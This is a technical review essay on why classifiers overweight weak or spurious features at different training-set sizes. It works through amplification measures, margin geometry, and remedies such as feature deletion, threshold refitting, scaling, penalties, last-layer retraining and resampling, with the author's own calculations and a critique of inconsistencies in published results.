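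### Amplification, skew and error rates

These experiments use the measure from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021). It compares the share of each group of cases that the classifier assigns to a class with the share that actually belongs to that class. The skew in the 2018 study compares only the overall shares.

Suppose 20% of inverted images and 80% of the others are positive, and the two groups are equally large. A network that labels 15% and 85% as positive has an amplification of 0.05 but no skew. If it instead labels 30% and 90% as positive, it has a skew of 10 points but no amplification, because both groups shift by the same amount (own arithmetic). Hall and colleagues' results therefore cannot confirm or refute the 2018 claim about skew.

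An older measure, from Zhao and colleagues' image-labelling study, can mix the two. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed that study's predictions and found that the model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the decision threshold to correct this reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, so almost all of it had come from the misplaced threshold.

The newer measure has a different weakness when data are scarce. With equally common classes and groups, as in the images above, it equals

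amplification = (share of exceptions × error rate on exceptions) − (share of the rest × error rate on the rest)

where an exception is an image whose inversion disagrees with its label (own derivation). With 20% exceptions, error rates of 50% on the exceptions and 5% on the rest give 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. If scarce data raise these error rates to 70% and 15%, amplification falls to 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.02, even though the gap between the error rates has widened from 45 to 55 points (own arithmetic).

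The fall that Hall and colleagues saw at the smallest sample sizes could therefore have occurred even if reliance stayed the same or grew. They published separate accuracies for exceptions and other images as training progressed. The same breakdown by sample size would show how reliance changed.

### Small samples hide fine differences first

Lee and colleagues' study of biomedical data measured something closer to feature weights. They trained random forests on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, ranked the features by importance, and repeated this with fewer and fewer examples. On the synthetic data, the ranking changed slowly while the AUC stayed above about 0.8 and much faster once it fell below that.

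An unstable ranking shows that the forests no longer distinguished the features, but chance errors in both directions would also make the ranking unstable, even if weak features gained no importance on average. The distributions of importance scores, which overlapped heavily with 10 examples, are better evidence of flattening.

Correlations between features may explain why the real datasets gave mixed results. If two features carry similar information, removing one can change the importance of the other, which distorts the comparison between removing features and removing examples. Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the six datasets after dropping correlated features in stages. In 16 of 20 analyses, dropping more correlated features favoured the expected pattern, in which removing examples changes the ranking more than removing features does. The 20 analyses applied four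 similar measures to the same five datasets, so they count as far fewer than 20 independent tests.

Their theory can also be used to estimate how much data a forest needs to tell two features apart. In their synthetic data, the twentieth feature has 20 times the weight of the first. If the features take only the values 0 and 1, about 30% of examples are close enough to the threshold for the difference between these two features to decide the label. A sample of 34 then contains about ten such examples, which is enough to tell the features apart in 89% of cases. For the tenth and eleventh features, only about 1.5% of examples are close enough, so it takes a sample of about 650 to get ten (own calculation).

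As training data shrinks, small differences in importance between features therefore become hard to detect long before large ones do. A sample of 100 examples is far too small to rank features of similar importance, but it can still separate the strongest from the weakest.

### A peak at intermediate sample sizes

Reliance can rise and then fall with sample size even in a linear model. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied labels that depend only on a set of core features, plus noise. A second set of features, the spurious ones, correlates with the core features but adds no information about the label. To measure reliance, they combine one case's spurious features with an unrelated case's core features, then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the first case's label. A model that ignores the spurious features scores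 zero.

Ordinary linear regression has zero reliance on average once there are at least as many examples as features, but this no longer holds when a ridge penalty on squared weights is added. As the penalty grows, reliance first rises because the model spreads weight from the core features to the spurious ones that resemble them. It then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the weights towards zero.

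A shortage of examples works like a penalty. In Bombari and Mondelli's formula, the penalty enters through an effective strength τ, which also depends on the number of features per example. Suppose there are 400 core features and 400 spurious ones, all with variance 1, and each spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with one core feature. The table gives the result when the explicit penalty is close to zero (own calculation from their formula).

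| Training examples | Effective penalty τ | Reliance on spurious features | Spurious weight / core weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.4 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 600 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Increasing the training set from 50 examples to 400 makes the model's output depend five times as strongly on the spurious features, even though their weight relative to the core features falls. With 50 examples, the model has learned little that generalizes to new cases, so it relies only slightly on either set of features. Hall and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their smallest training sets.

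The zero at 800 examples is an average. Noise in the labels still gives each spurious feature a random weight, and these weights are largest when the numbers of examples and features are about equal.

In a network, reliance can persist beyond that point. Bombari and Mondelli analysed networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the hidden units far outnumber the examples, such a network behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty of

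effective penalty = c × (number of input features / number of examples)

plus a term for any explicit penalty. The constant c measures how far the hidden units depart from linearity, and is about 0.1 for the common tanh function. With 800 features and 2,000 examples, the effective penalty is 0.04, and cutting the data to 400 examples raises it to 0.2 (own arithmetic). More data reduces this penalty but never removes it, so the network keeps some reliance on the spurious features where plain linear regression would have none. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer network trained with almost no penalty also relied on spurious features.

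*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* describes a peak in a different quantity, the gap in test error between two groups. The paper compares the gap when one model is trained on both groups with the gap when each group has its own model. Amplification means the gap is larger for the shared model. For very large models with almost no penalty, amplification was greatest when there were about as many features as examples. Amplification occurred even when the groups were equally large and the data contained no spurious correlations.

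The cause is partly a familiar problem in regression. A model with just enough freedom to fit every training label has to use extreme weights to fit the noise. The amounts below are what noise adds to the average squared error on new cases, in multiples of the noise variance, for ordinary linear regression with 400 independent features of equal variance. I calculated them from the standard formula.

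| Training examples | Added error |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1 |
| 360 | 9 |
| 440 | 10 |
| 800 | 1 |

Increasing a dataset from 200 to 360 examples could therefore make the model worse. But this result concerns noise and the groups' error rates, so it does not test whether a classifier gives weak features too much weight.

### When more examples strengthen a shortcut

Nagarajan and colleagues identified a reason why a maximum-margin classifier may use a spurious feature even when the reliable features can classify every example. They call it geometric skew. Unlike their statistical skew, which fades with enough training, geometric skew affects the classifier that gradient descent approaches in the limit.

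The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Adding an example can never reduce the size of these weights, because the classifier must still satisfy all the earlier requirements. Nagarajan and colleagues found that larger samples of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs needed larger weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but they don't establish the cause.

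If we add a spurious feature that is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in most examples, the classifier can fit the data in two ways. It can use only the reliable features, which requires weights of some length A. Or it can use the spurious feature for the majority and the reliable features mainly for the exceptions. Fitting the exceptions alone requires weights of length E, which is much smaller than A because there are few of them. The second way usually needs smaller weights in total, so it is usually the maximum-margin solution.

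Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the weight on the spurious feature lies between

1 − 2√(E/A) and A/E − 1

If E/A is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. If E/A is 0.8, it is at most 0.25 (own arithmetic). Reversing the spurious feature in a majority example lowers its margin by twice this weight, so a weight above ½ is enough to misclassify the examples nearest the boundary. For E/A between ¼ and ½, the bounds allow any weight from 0 to 1.

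Under this argument, a larger dataset can increase the reliance, but it doesn't always. Suppose the required length grows with the square root of the number of examples. Then a dataset with 4% exceptions has E/A = 0.2 whether it contains 1,000 examples or 100,000. But if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and the number of exceptions stays at 40, E/A falls to 0.063, and the lower bound on the spurious weight rises from 0.11 to 0.50 (own arithmetic). Adding thousands of photographs of cows on grass, without any more of cows on sand, could have this effect.

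With very few examples, more data can increase reliance even if the share of exceptions stays the same. Suppose the examples are nearly orthogonal apart from the spurious feature, so fitting each one takes a separate adjustment to the weights. If each example has a squared length of L², the maximum-margin weight on the spurious feature is

(majority examples − exceptions) / (all examples + L²)

With L² = 10,000 and 10% exceptions, this weight is 0.008 for 100 examples and 0.073 for 1,000 (own derivation). The classifier relies little on a shortcut that helps with only a few examples, because it can fit those examples one by one with smaller weights.

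Nagarajan and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation instead of the sample size. As the correlation grew stronger, a maximum-margin classifier for handwritten digits became less accurate on test images in which the correlation was reversed. They also added coloured lines to CIFAR-10 photographs, with colours that correlated with the class only in training. A ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy when the correlation changed. They attribute this to the same geometry, because fitting a larger share of the photographs required larger weights. Measuring reliance on the lines at several sample sizes, with the share of exceptions fixed, would directly test the prediction about training data.

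### Memorising the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that increasing a model's size far beyond what it needs to fit the training data can raise the error on minority groups, even while the average error falls. The effect depended on how common the majority groups were and how noisy the spurious feature was.

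A model large enough to memorise examples can rely on either the spurious or the core feature and memorise the examples that feature gets wrong. Suppose 300 of 3,000 examples are exceptions to the spurious feature, and a noisy core feature misclassifies 16%, or 480. If the spurious feature is otherwise nearly noiseless, relying on it leaves fewer examples to memorise. Doubling the data raises the counts to 600 and 960 (own arithmetic), so the spurious feature still leaves fewer. More data from the same mixture will therefore not make such a model switch to the core feature.

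As Bombari and Mondelli note, Sagawa and colleagues studied training that gives minority examples extra weight in the loss. Enough extra weight can cancel the correlation between the spurious feature and the label in a small model, but it has little lasting effect in a model that fits every example, so the model again relies on the spurious feature. Without the extra weight, a small model might have relied on that feature too.

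Sagawa and colleagues lowered the error on the worst-affected group by discarding examples until all the groups were the same size, which left only a small part of the data. Discarding majority examples also removed the correlation that made the shortcut useful, so the improvement does not show that having less data helps in itself. A random subset of the same size would have kept the correlation.

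### Fine-tuning on a few examples

A language model adapted to a new task with a few dozen labelled texts could have similar problems. Hall and colleagues list language modelling among the areas that need further study, but the theory for linear classifiers gives a rough prediction when training adjusts only the last layer.

Suppose that layer receives 768 features, as in the smaller version of the language model BERT. Within each class, the features are independent, and half have variance 1 (the reliable ones) while half have variance 10 (the noisy ones). The distance between class means is the same for every feature. The optimal weight of a noisy feature is then a tenth of a reliable feature's. Under the earlier approximation, the maximum-margin classifier gives a noisy feature 0.87 times the weight of a reliable one with 64 examples, and 0.60 times with 200 (own calculation). Roughly tripling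 the data would remove only about a third of the excess relative weight.

Features in a pretrained model are usually correlated, which changes these figures. Many may repeat the same information, so the model may effectively have fewer than 768 features. Training all the layers would change the features as well as their weights. Pretraining can also reduce reliance on a shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' work, it did so for networks that had already learned to recognise dogs and cats. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune one pretrained model on nested samples of 32 to 10,000 texts, keeping the planted signal and number of updates the same, and report accuracy on exceptions separately.

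### What decides the direction

How scarcity changes the relative weights of independent features depends mainly on their variances. The approximation for the maximum-margin classifier divides each feature's mean difference by its variance plus a constant h, which grows as examples become scarcer.

The table compares three kinds of weak feature with a strong feature whose variance and mean difference are both 1. Two are the noisy and faint features from the previous section. The third, a quiet feature, has a low variance, but its class means are so close together that it should still get little weight. Each weak feature should get a tenth of the strong feature's weight. I calculated the values in the table by dividing the weak feature's weight by the strong feature's.

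| Weak feature | Mean difference | Variance | Plentiful data (h = 0) | h = 1 | h = 10 | h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Faint | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Quiet | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

When data is scarce, the noisy feature's relative weight rises, the faint feature's stays the same and the quiet feature's falls. Leino and colleagues tested only noisy features in their synthetic experiments. In small samples, the chance errors described earlier also enlarge small weights, mainly those of faint features.

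More data can increase reliance on a spurious feature that is much less noisy than the core feature. Suppose the spurious feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the core feature has means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 1 within each class. The spurious feature's variance within a class is only 0.36. The classifier gives it 0.8 times the weight of the core feature when data is very scarce, and 2.2 times the weight when data is unlimited (own arithmetic). Reliance increases because the spurious feature is the better predictor in the population that supplies the examples. Collecting more examples from that population cannot protect the classifier if the correlation later changes.

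## What reduces the overweighting, and at what cost?

Leino and colleagues tried to repair trained classifiers by deleting some of their features. This cut the skew sharply on several datasets, but their main method hardly worked on the synthetic data they had built to show the effect. Whether a remedy helps depends on whether the classifier has a misplaced threshold, badly proportioned weights, or both.

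### Deleting features after training

Both of their methods rank features by influence, which is the average slope of the classifier's output with respect to a feature:

influence of feature j = average over all cases of ∂(score) / ∂xⱼ

In a linear classifier, the slope is the same for every case, so a feature's influence is its weight. In a deep network, the definition is applied to the features that feed the last layer, where a feature's influence is again its weight.

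Influence does not account for how much a feature varies. Suppose training gives the strong blood reading a weight of 1 and the weak one a weight of 0.3, three times its proper value. The weak reading then has 30% of the strong one's influence, but its standard deviation is 3.2 times as large, so it makes scores vary almost as much between patients (own arithmetic).

Feature parity, the simpler method, deletes features that point towards the class with more of them until both classes have the same number. Ranking the features by influence protects the useful ones, so the method presumably deletes the least influential first.

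The other method, influence-directed experts, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier as usual and compute each feature's influence.
2. Keep the α features with the most positive influence and the β features with the most negative influence. Set all other weights to zero, without retraining.
3. Try many pairs of α and β, and discard any pair that makes more training errors than the original classifier.
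4. Choose the remaining pair with the smallest absolute skew, and break ties by accuracy.

As a baseline, Leino and colleagues trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty and chose the penalty's strength by the same criteria. The table gives skew in percentage points, then accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Before | Parity | Experts | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smokers | 47.4 / 50.0 | 45.4 / 50.7 | 8.0 / 59.0 | 33.0 / 51.2 |
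| prostate | 47.3 / 52.7 | 47.2 / 52.8 | 10.0 / 90.2 | 28.1 / 71.3 |
| synthetic | 24.1 / 74.9 | 17.2 / 77.9 | 23.6 / 74.8 | 5.7 / 71.4 |
| colon | 23.1 / 58.5 | 22.9 / 58.7 | 22.6 / 58.7 | 35.5 / 64.5 |
| glioma | 17.4 / 76.3 | 17.4 / 76.3 | 12.2 / 76.7 | 17.0 / 75.4 |
| CelebA | 7.7 / 79.6 | 7.7 / 79.6 | 0.2 / 79.9 | not tested |
| arcene | 2.7 / 68.9 | 0.6 / 69.0 | 1.2 / 74.2 | 1.7 / 69.4 |
| bird or frog | 1.8 / 93.0 | 1.7 / 93.1 | 0.4 / 94.0 | 2.7 / 92.9 |
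| pc/mac | 1.6 / 89.0 | 1.6 / 89.0 | 1.4 / 88.0 | 1.6 / 89.0 |
| micromass | 0.68 / 98.4 | 0.66 / 98.4 | 0.69 / 98.4 | 0.68 / 98.4 |

Experts gave the lowest skew on seven of the ten datasets. The improvement on the prostate dataset is far too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences mean little because the test sets were small. The colon dataset has 62 examples, so if a quarter of them formed the test set, 20 runs would produce about 320 predictions, and a change of 0.2 points would be about one prediction (own arithmetic).

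Parity is a fairly direct test of the asymmetry explanation, and it had little effect on most datasets. Smokers still had a skew of 45 points with equal numbers of features on each side. One could reply that parity deletes the features that matter least, so the remaining ones may still favour one class. If so, the number of features on each side is the wrong thing to equalise.

### Where the paper's figures disagree

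The text and table give different starting accuracies for Prostate, and the table's skew of 10.0 points after the repair is impossible. Skew can't exceed the error rate, which was 9.8% after the repair because accuracy was 90.2%. The conference version by Leino and colleagues gives a skew of 9.8, which must be the correct value. At that skew, all the remaining errors fell on one side, so moving the threshold would probably have raised the accuracy further.

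For CelebA, experts removed 95% of the skew according to the introductions of both versions, about 98% according to the results section, and 97% when calculated from the table. The results section also states that the L1 penalty never removed as much skew as the new methods, but on the synthetic data the penalty removed far more than either.

With the L1 penalty, accuracy on colon was 64.5% and the skew was 35.5 points. A classifier that always predicted the larger class would produce exactly these figures, because the two classes' shares are 64.5% and 35.5%. The six-point gain in accuracy may therefore not be a real improvement.

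### Which data guided the search

The formula for choosing α and β minimises skew over the distribution that generates the data, which nobody can observe directly. Leino and colleagues must have estimated this skew from examples, but they don't say which ones or mention a validation set. The formula measures error on the training set, while the table reports skew on the test set.

If the search had used test data, the results would make the method look better than it is. With 5,966 features, the prostate dataset allows almost nine million pairs of α and β (own arithmetic), and some of them would have a low skew on a small test set by chance. But the results for the linear classifiers suggest that the search did not use test data. If it had, it should have found something better than 23.6 points on the synthetic dataset, and it is unlikely to have chosen an L1 penalty that raised the skew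 on the colon dataset.

If the search was run on the training data, that would explain why the synthetic and prostate results differ. A classifier that fits every training example has no skew on those examples, so the search has nothing to improve. This may have happened on the synthetic data. On the prostate data, the original classifier predicted one class almost every time, so it probably made many training errors that the search could reduce.

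The CelebA result remains uncertain. The network trained until convergence, and if it fitted all its training images, a search on those images could not have found the skew that appeared on new ones. But the final skew of 0.2 points is credible if the search used a large separate set, since by my calculation such a skew has a standard error of 0.3 points on about 20,000 test images.

### Why deletion failed on the synthetic data

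All the weak features in the synthetic data have mean zero in class 0, so deleting them leaves that class's average score unchanged, almost exactly at the threshold of zero. The experts method does not move the intercept, so the classifier still misclassifies about half of class 0 until almost all the weak features are gone.

Keeping only the most influential features does not help either. After one training step, strong and weak features have the same weight on average, but the weak features' weights are noisier. The largest weights among 1,000 weak features therefore usually exceed the strong feature's weight, so the search keeps weak features first.

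Feature parity includes a correction to the intercept, equal to the sum of each deleted weight times its feature's mean. The paper's formula subtracts this sum, but keeping the average score unchanged would require adding it. On the synthetic data, parity deletes nearly a thousand features with an overall mean of 0.5. With either sign, the correction would outweigh the remaining scores and put every case in the same class, giving 50% accuracy. The reported accuracy was 77.9%, so Leino and colleagues probably didn't apply the correction here.

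They describe it as a step for models with an intercept, so one possible reason is that these classifiers had none. Without an intercept, and with weights of equal size, the two strong features and five weak ones would give a skew of 17 points and an accuracy of 76% (own calculation), close to the published result for parity. A missing intercept would also explain the original skew of 24 points. The code or the fitted intercepts would show whether the classifiers lacked one.

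The L1 penalty reduced the skew to 5.7 points mainly by shifting errors from one class to the other. Class 0 cases misclassified as class 1 fell from 24.6% to 17.2% of all cases, while class 1 cases misclassified as class 0 rose from 0.5% to 11.5% (own arithmetic). Accuracy fell by 3.5 points. According to the earlier approximation for long training on 100 examples, a well-placed threshold would have given more than 98% accuracy on such data.

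### Moving the threshold instead

Leino and colleagues did not compare their methods with moving the threshold, although deleting features can have the same effect. In a deep network with rectified units, features are never negative, so deleting one with a positive weight lowers the scores and deleting one with a negative weight raises them. By varying α and β separately, the search can shift the scores until the network predicts the two classes about equally often, whether or not the deleted features had too much weight.

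A rough calculation separates the two effects. It assumes that the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, as in the Gaussian model, and uses the published skew and accuracy to locate the threshold. On CelebA, moving the threshold to the midpoint would remove nearly all the skew and raise accuracy from 79.6% to about 80.5%, slightly above the 79.9% that experts reached. On arcene, the best threshold would leave accuracy at 68.9%, while experts reached 74.2% (own calculation). If the arcene gain is not due to a small test set, it must come from better weights. Experts may therefore have corrected the threshold on CelebA and the weights on arcene.

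Refitting the threshold requires scores for cases that the classifier did not train on, since the problem may not show in its training scores. The simplest way is to hold out some cases and set the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. For scores that overlap as much as those on CelebA, 20 held-out cases would leave a typical skew of about 6 points, and 2,000 would leave about 0.6 (own calculation). With a small dataset, cross-validation avoids setting aside so many examples, because it scores each case with a classifier trained on the others.

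When one class is more common and the features are poor, some skew is unavoidable. The threshold should then minimise errors on held-out data, unless equal treatment of the classes matters more than total errors.

No one seems to have tested threshold refitting on the 2018 data. The closest evidence is Wang and Russakovsky's reanalysis, where moving the threshold removed almost all the measured amplification in an image-labelling model.

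### Centring, scaling and penalties

Centring addresses the threshold before training instead of afterwards. When the classes differ in size, the right amount to subtract is the midpoint between the two class means, because the overall average lies closer to the larger class. Centring has little downside unless the data are mostly zeros, as word counts are. It then replaces the zeros with other numbers, and the data take up much more memory.

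Scaling mainly corrects the weights. It reduces the error of the first step and should also reduce the error that remains after long training on few examples. For the synthetic data with 256 weak features and 100 examples, dividing each feature by its overall standard deviation before training would lower the maximum-margin classifier's weak-to-strong weight ratio from 0.65 to 0.11 in the original units, close to the optimum of 0.10 (own calculation from the earlier approximation).

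Scaling can do harm when a feature is rare. A word that appears in one of 100 documents has a standard deviation of 0.1, so scaling makes its values ten times larger, even though one document is almost no evidence of whether the word is informative. Scaling also does not remove the excess weight on groups of correlated features.

An L2 penalty reduces both the inflation and the chance errors of the weights. Salehi and colleagues showed this in theory and in simulations with 250 features. For each ratio of examples to features, one penalty strength minimised the squared error of the weights, while a stronger penalty shrank them too much. Their features all had the same variance and a mean of zero, and their model had no intercept, so the results don't cover class skew or features that differ in noise.

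When features differ in noise, an L2 penalty can further distort their relative weights, because it acts like adding a constant to every variance, as scarce data also does. Scaling the features first largely prevents this. Leaving the intercept out of the penalty also matters, because a penalised intercept can stay too close to zero.

An L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero, which suits problems where few features matter. Salehi and colleagues derive how often it makes the wrong choice. Let λ be the penalty, s the standard deviation of the noise in the estimates, and u the standard deviation of the useful weights on the same scale. Then

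chance of keeping a useless feature = 2Φ(−λ/s)

chance of losing a useful feature = 1 − 2Φ(−λ/√(s² + u²))

A penalty of twice s keeps only 5% of the useless features, but it also removes 63% of the useful ones if u is twice s, and 31% if u is five times s. I calculated these percentages by treating s as fixed, although it depends on λ. When the information is spread over hundreds of weak features, as in the synthetic data, losing many of them can harm the classifier more than the noise they add.

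The next table compares the simpler measures.

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Main cost or limit | Evidence on the 2018 kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | threshold | memory, for data with many zeros | theory only |
| Refitting the threshold | threshold | needs unseen cases | theory only |
| Scaling | weights on noisy features | magnifies rare features | theory only |
| L2 penalty | inflation and chance errors | can favour noisy features | theory only |
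| L1 penalty | useless features | deletes useful weak ones | mixed results |
| More examples | skew and excess weights | cost of collecting them | worked on synthetic data |

Centring and scaling are easy enough to try first, and most software libraries offer both in one step. An experiment on the seven real datasets could apply them separately and together, then add threshold refitting and feature deletion. It should report the signed skew of each run, so that errors in opposite directions are not mistaken for a systematic preference.

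### Retraining the last layer

In a deep network, the earlier layers may compute the right features even when the predictions rely on the wrong ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. The network classified only 73.8% of its worst group correctly, where a group is a combination of bird type and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network classified 93.7% of the worst group correctly, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds.

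The network therefore had information about the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's scores were close to the sum of one score for the bird and another for the background, so it behaved much like a linear classifier with two features. However, the network had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned to recognise birds there.

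They also trained networks from random weights on images that combined an easy picture of a digit with a harder picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. But for two of the three kinds of harder picture, a new logistic regression could predict the harder picture's class from the network's internal features with high accuracy. It failed for the third kind, photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, it succeeded for all three kinds. A network can therefore learn a feature without using it in its predictions, but it may never learn a much harder feature if an easy one is perfectly predictive.

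Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network except for the last layer, which they replace. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set with equally sized groups. The table shows the effect on two image benchmarks and two text benchmarks.

| Task | Worst group before (%) | Worst group after (%) | Average before (%) | Average after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
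| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so the drop in average accuracy is what a user would see if the shortcut worked as often as it did in training. On the bird photographs, the overall error rate triples, from 1.9% to 5.8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often birds will appear against the wrong background and how much errors on those photographs matter.

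Part of the gain may come from a shift in the decision threshold. About 15% of the CelebA training faces have blond hair, compared with half of the faces in the balanced set. This difference alone raises the best intercept for "blond" by ln(85/15) = 1.73 (own arithmetic), so the network correctly labels more blond people of either gender.

Retraining also needs examples that the network has not seen, labeled for both the class and the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues used validation data, which worked better than reusing the training data. They kept every example from the smallest group and an equally large random sample from each of the others. This left few examples relative to the number of features, so the last layer could again have overweighted weak features. To limit this, they used an L1 penalty and averaged the weights from ten balanced samples.

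Retraining only the last layer cannot fully correct the overweighting. One test measured whether a network classifies objects by shape or by texture. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21% to 34%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 65%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81%, with an accuracy of 60%. Retraining the last layer on a mix of ordinary and altered images kept accuracy at 74.5%, but raised the share to only 31%.

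Later methods are meant to work without group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues describe one by Qiu and colleagues (2023), which retrains the last layer on withheld training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss. Mislabelled examples also tend to have a high loss, so this could amplify label errors.

### Resampling the training data

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) intervene earlier in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They prove that early in training, a two-layer network trained with the squared loss gives different outputs to examples with and without a common spurious feature. Their method, SPARE, groups the examples of each class by these early outputs and then draws examples from small groups more often. It needs no group labels, even for validation.

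They also work out when correction is most needed. A feature's noise-to-signal ratio is its noise divided by its strength. If classes are balanced and exceptions are rare, the core feature's contribution to the output early in training is at most about √2 times the spurious feature's ratio divided by the core feature's ratio. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most 0.14, on a scale where the correct output is 1 (own arithmetic). The network then relies almost entirely on the spurious feature for most examples.

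Yang and colleagues report better accuracy on the worst groups than earlier methods for finding groups without labels. But resampling cannot create new information about a rare group. Suppose a class has 950 ordinary examples and 50 exceptions, and the method draws from both groups equally often. Each exception appears 19 times as often as an ordinary example, and for estimating an average, the 1,000 examples are worth only about 190 equally weighted ones (own arithmetic). Resampling reduces reliance on the shortcut, but it also reduces the effective amount of data, which increases the chance errors in the classifier's weights.
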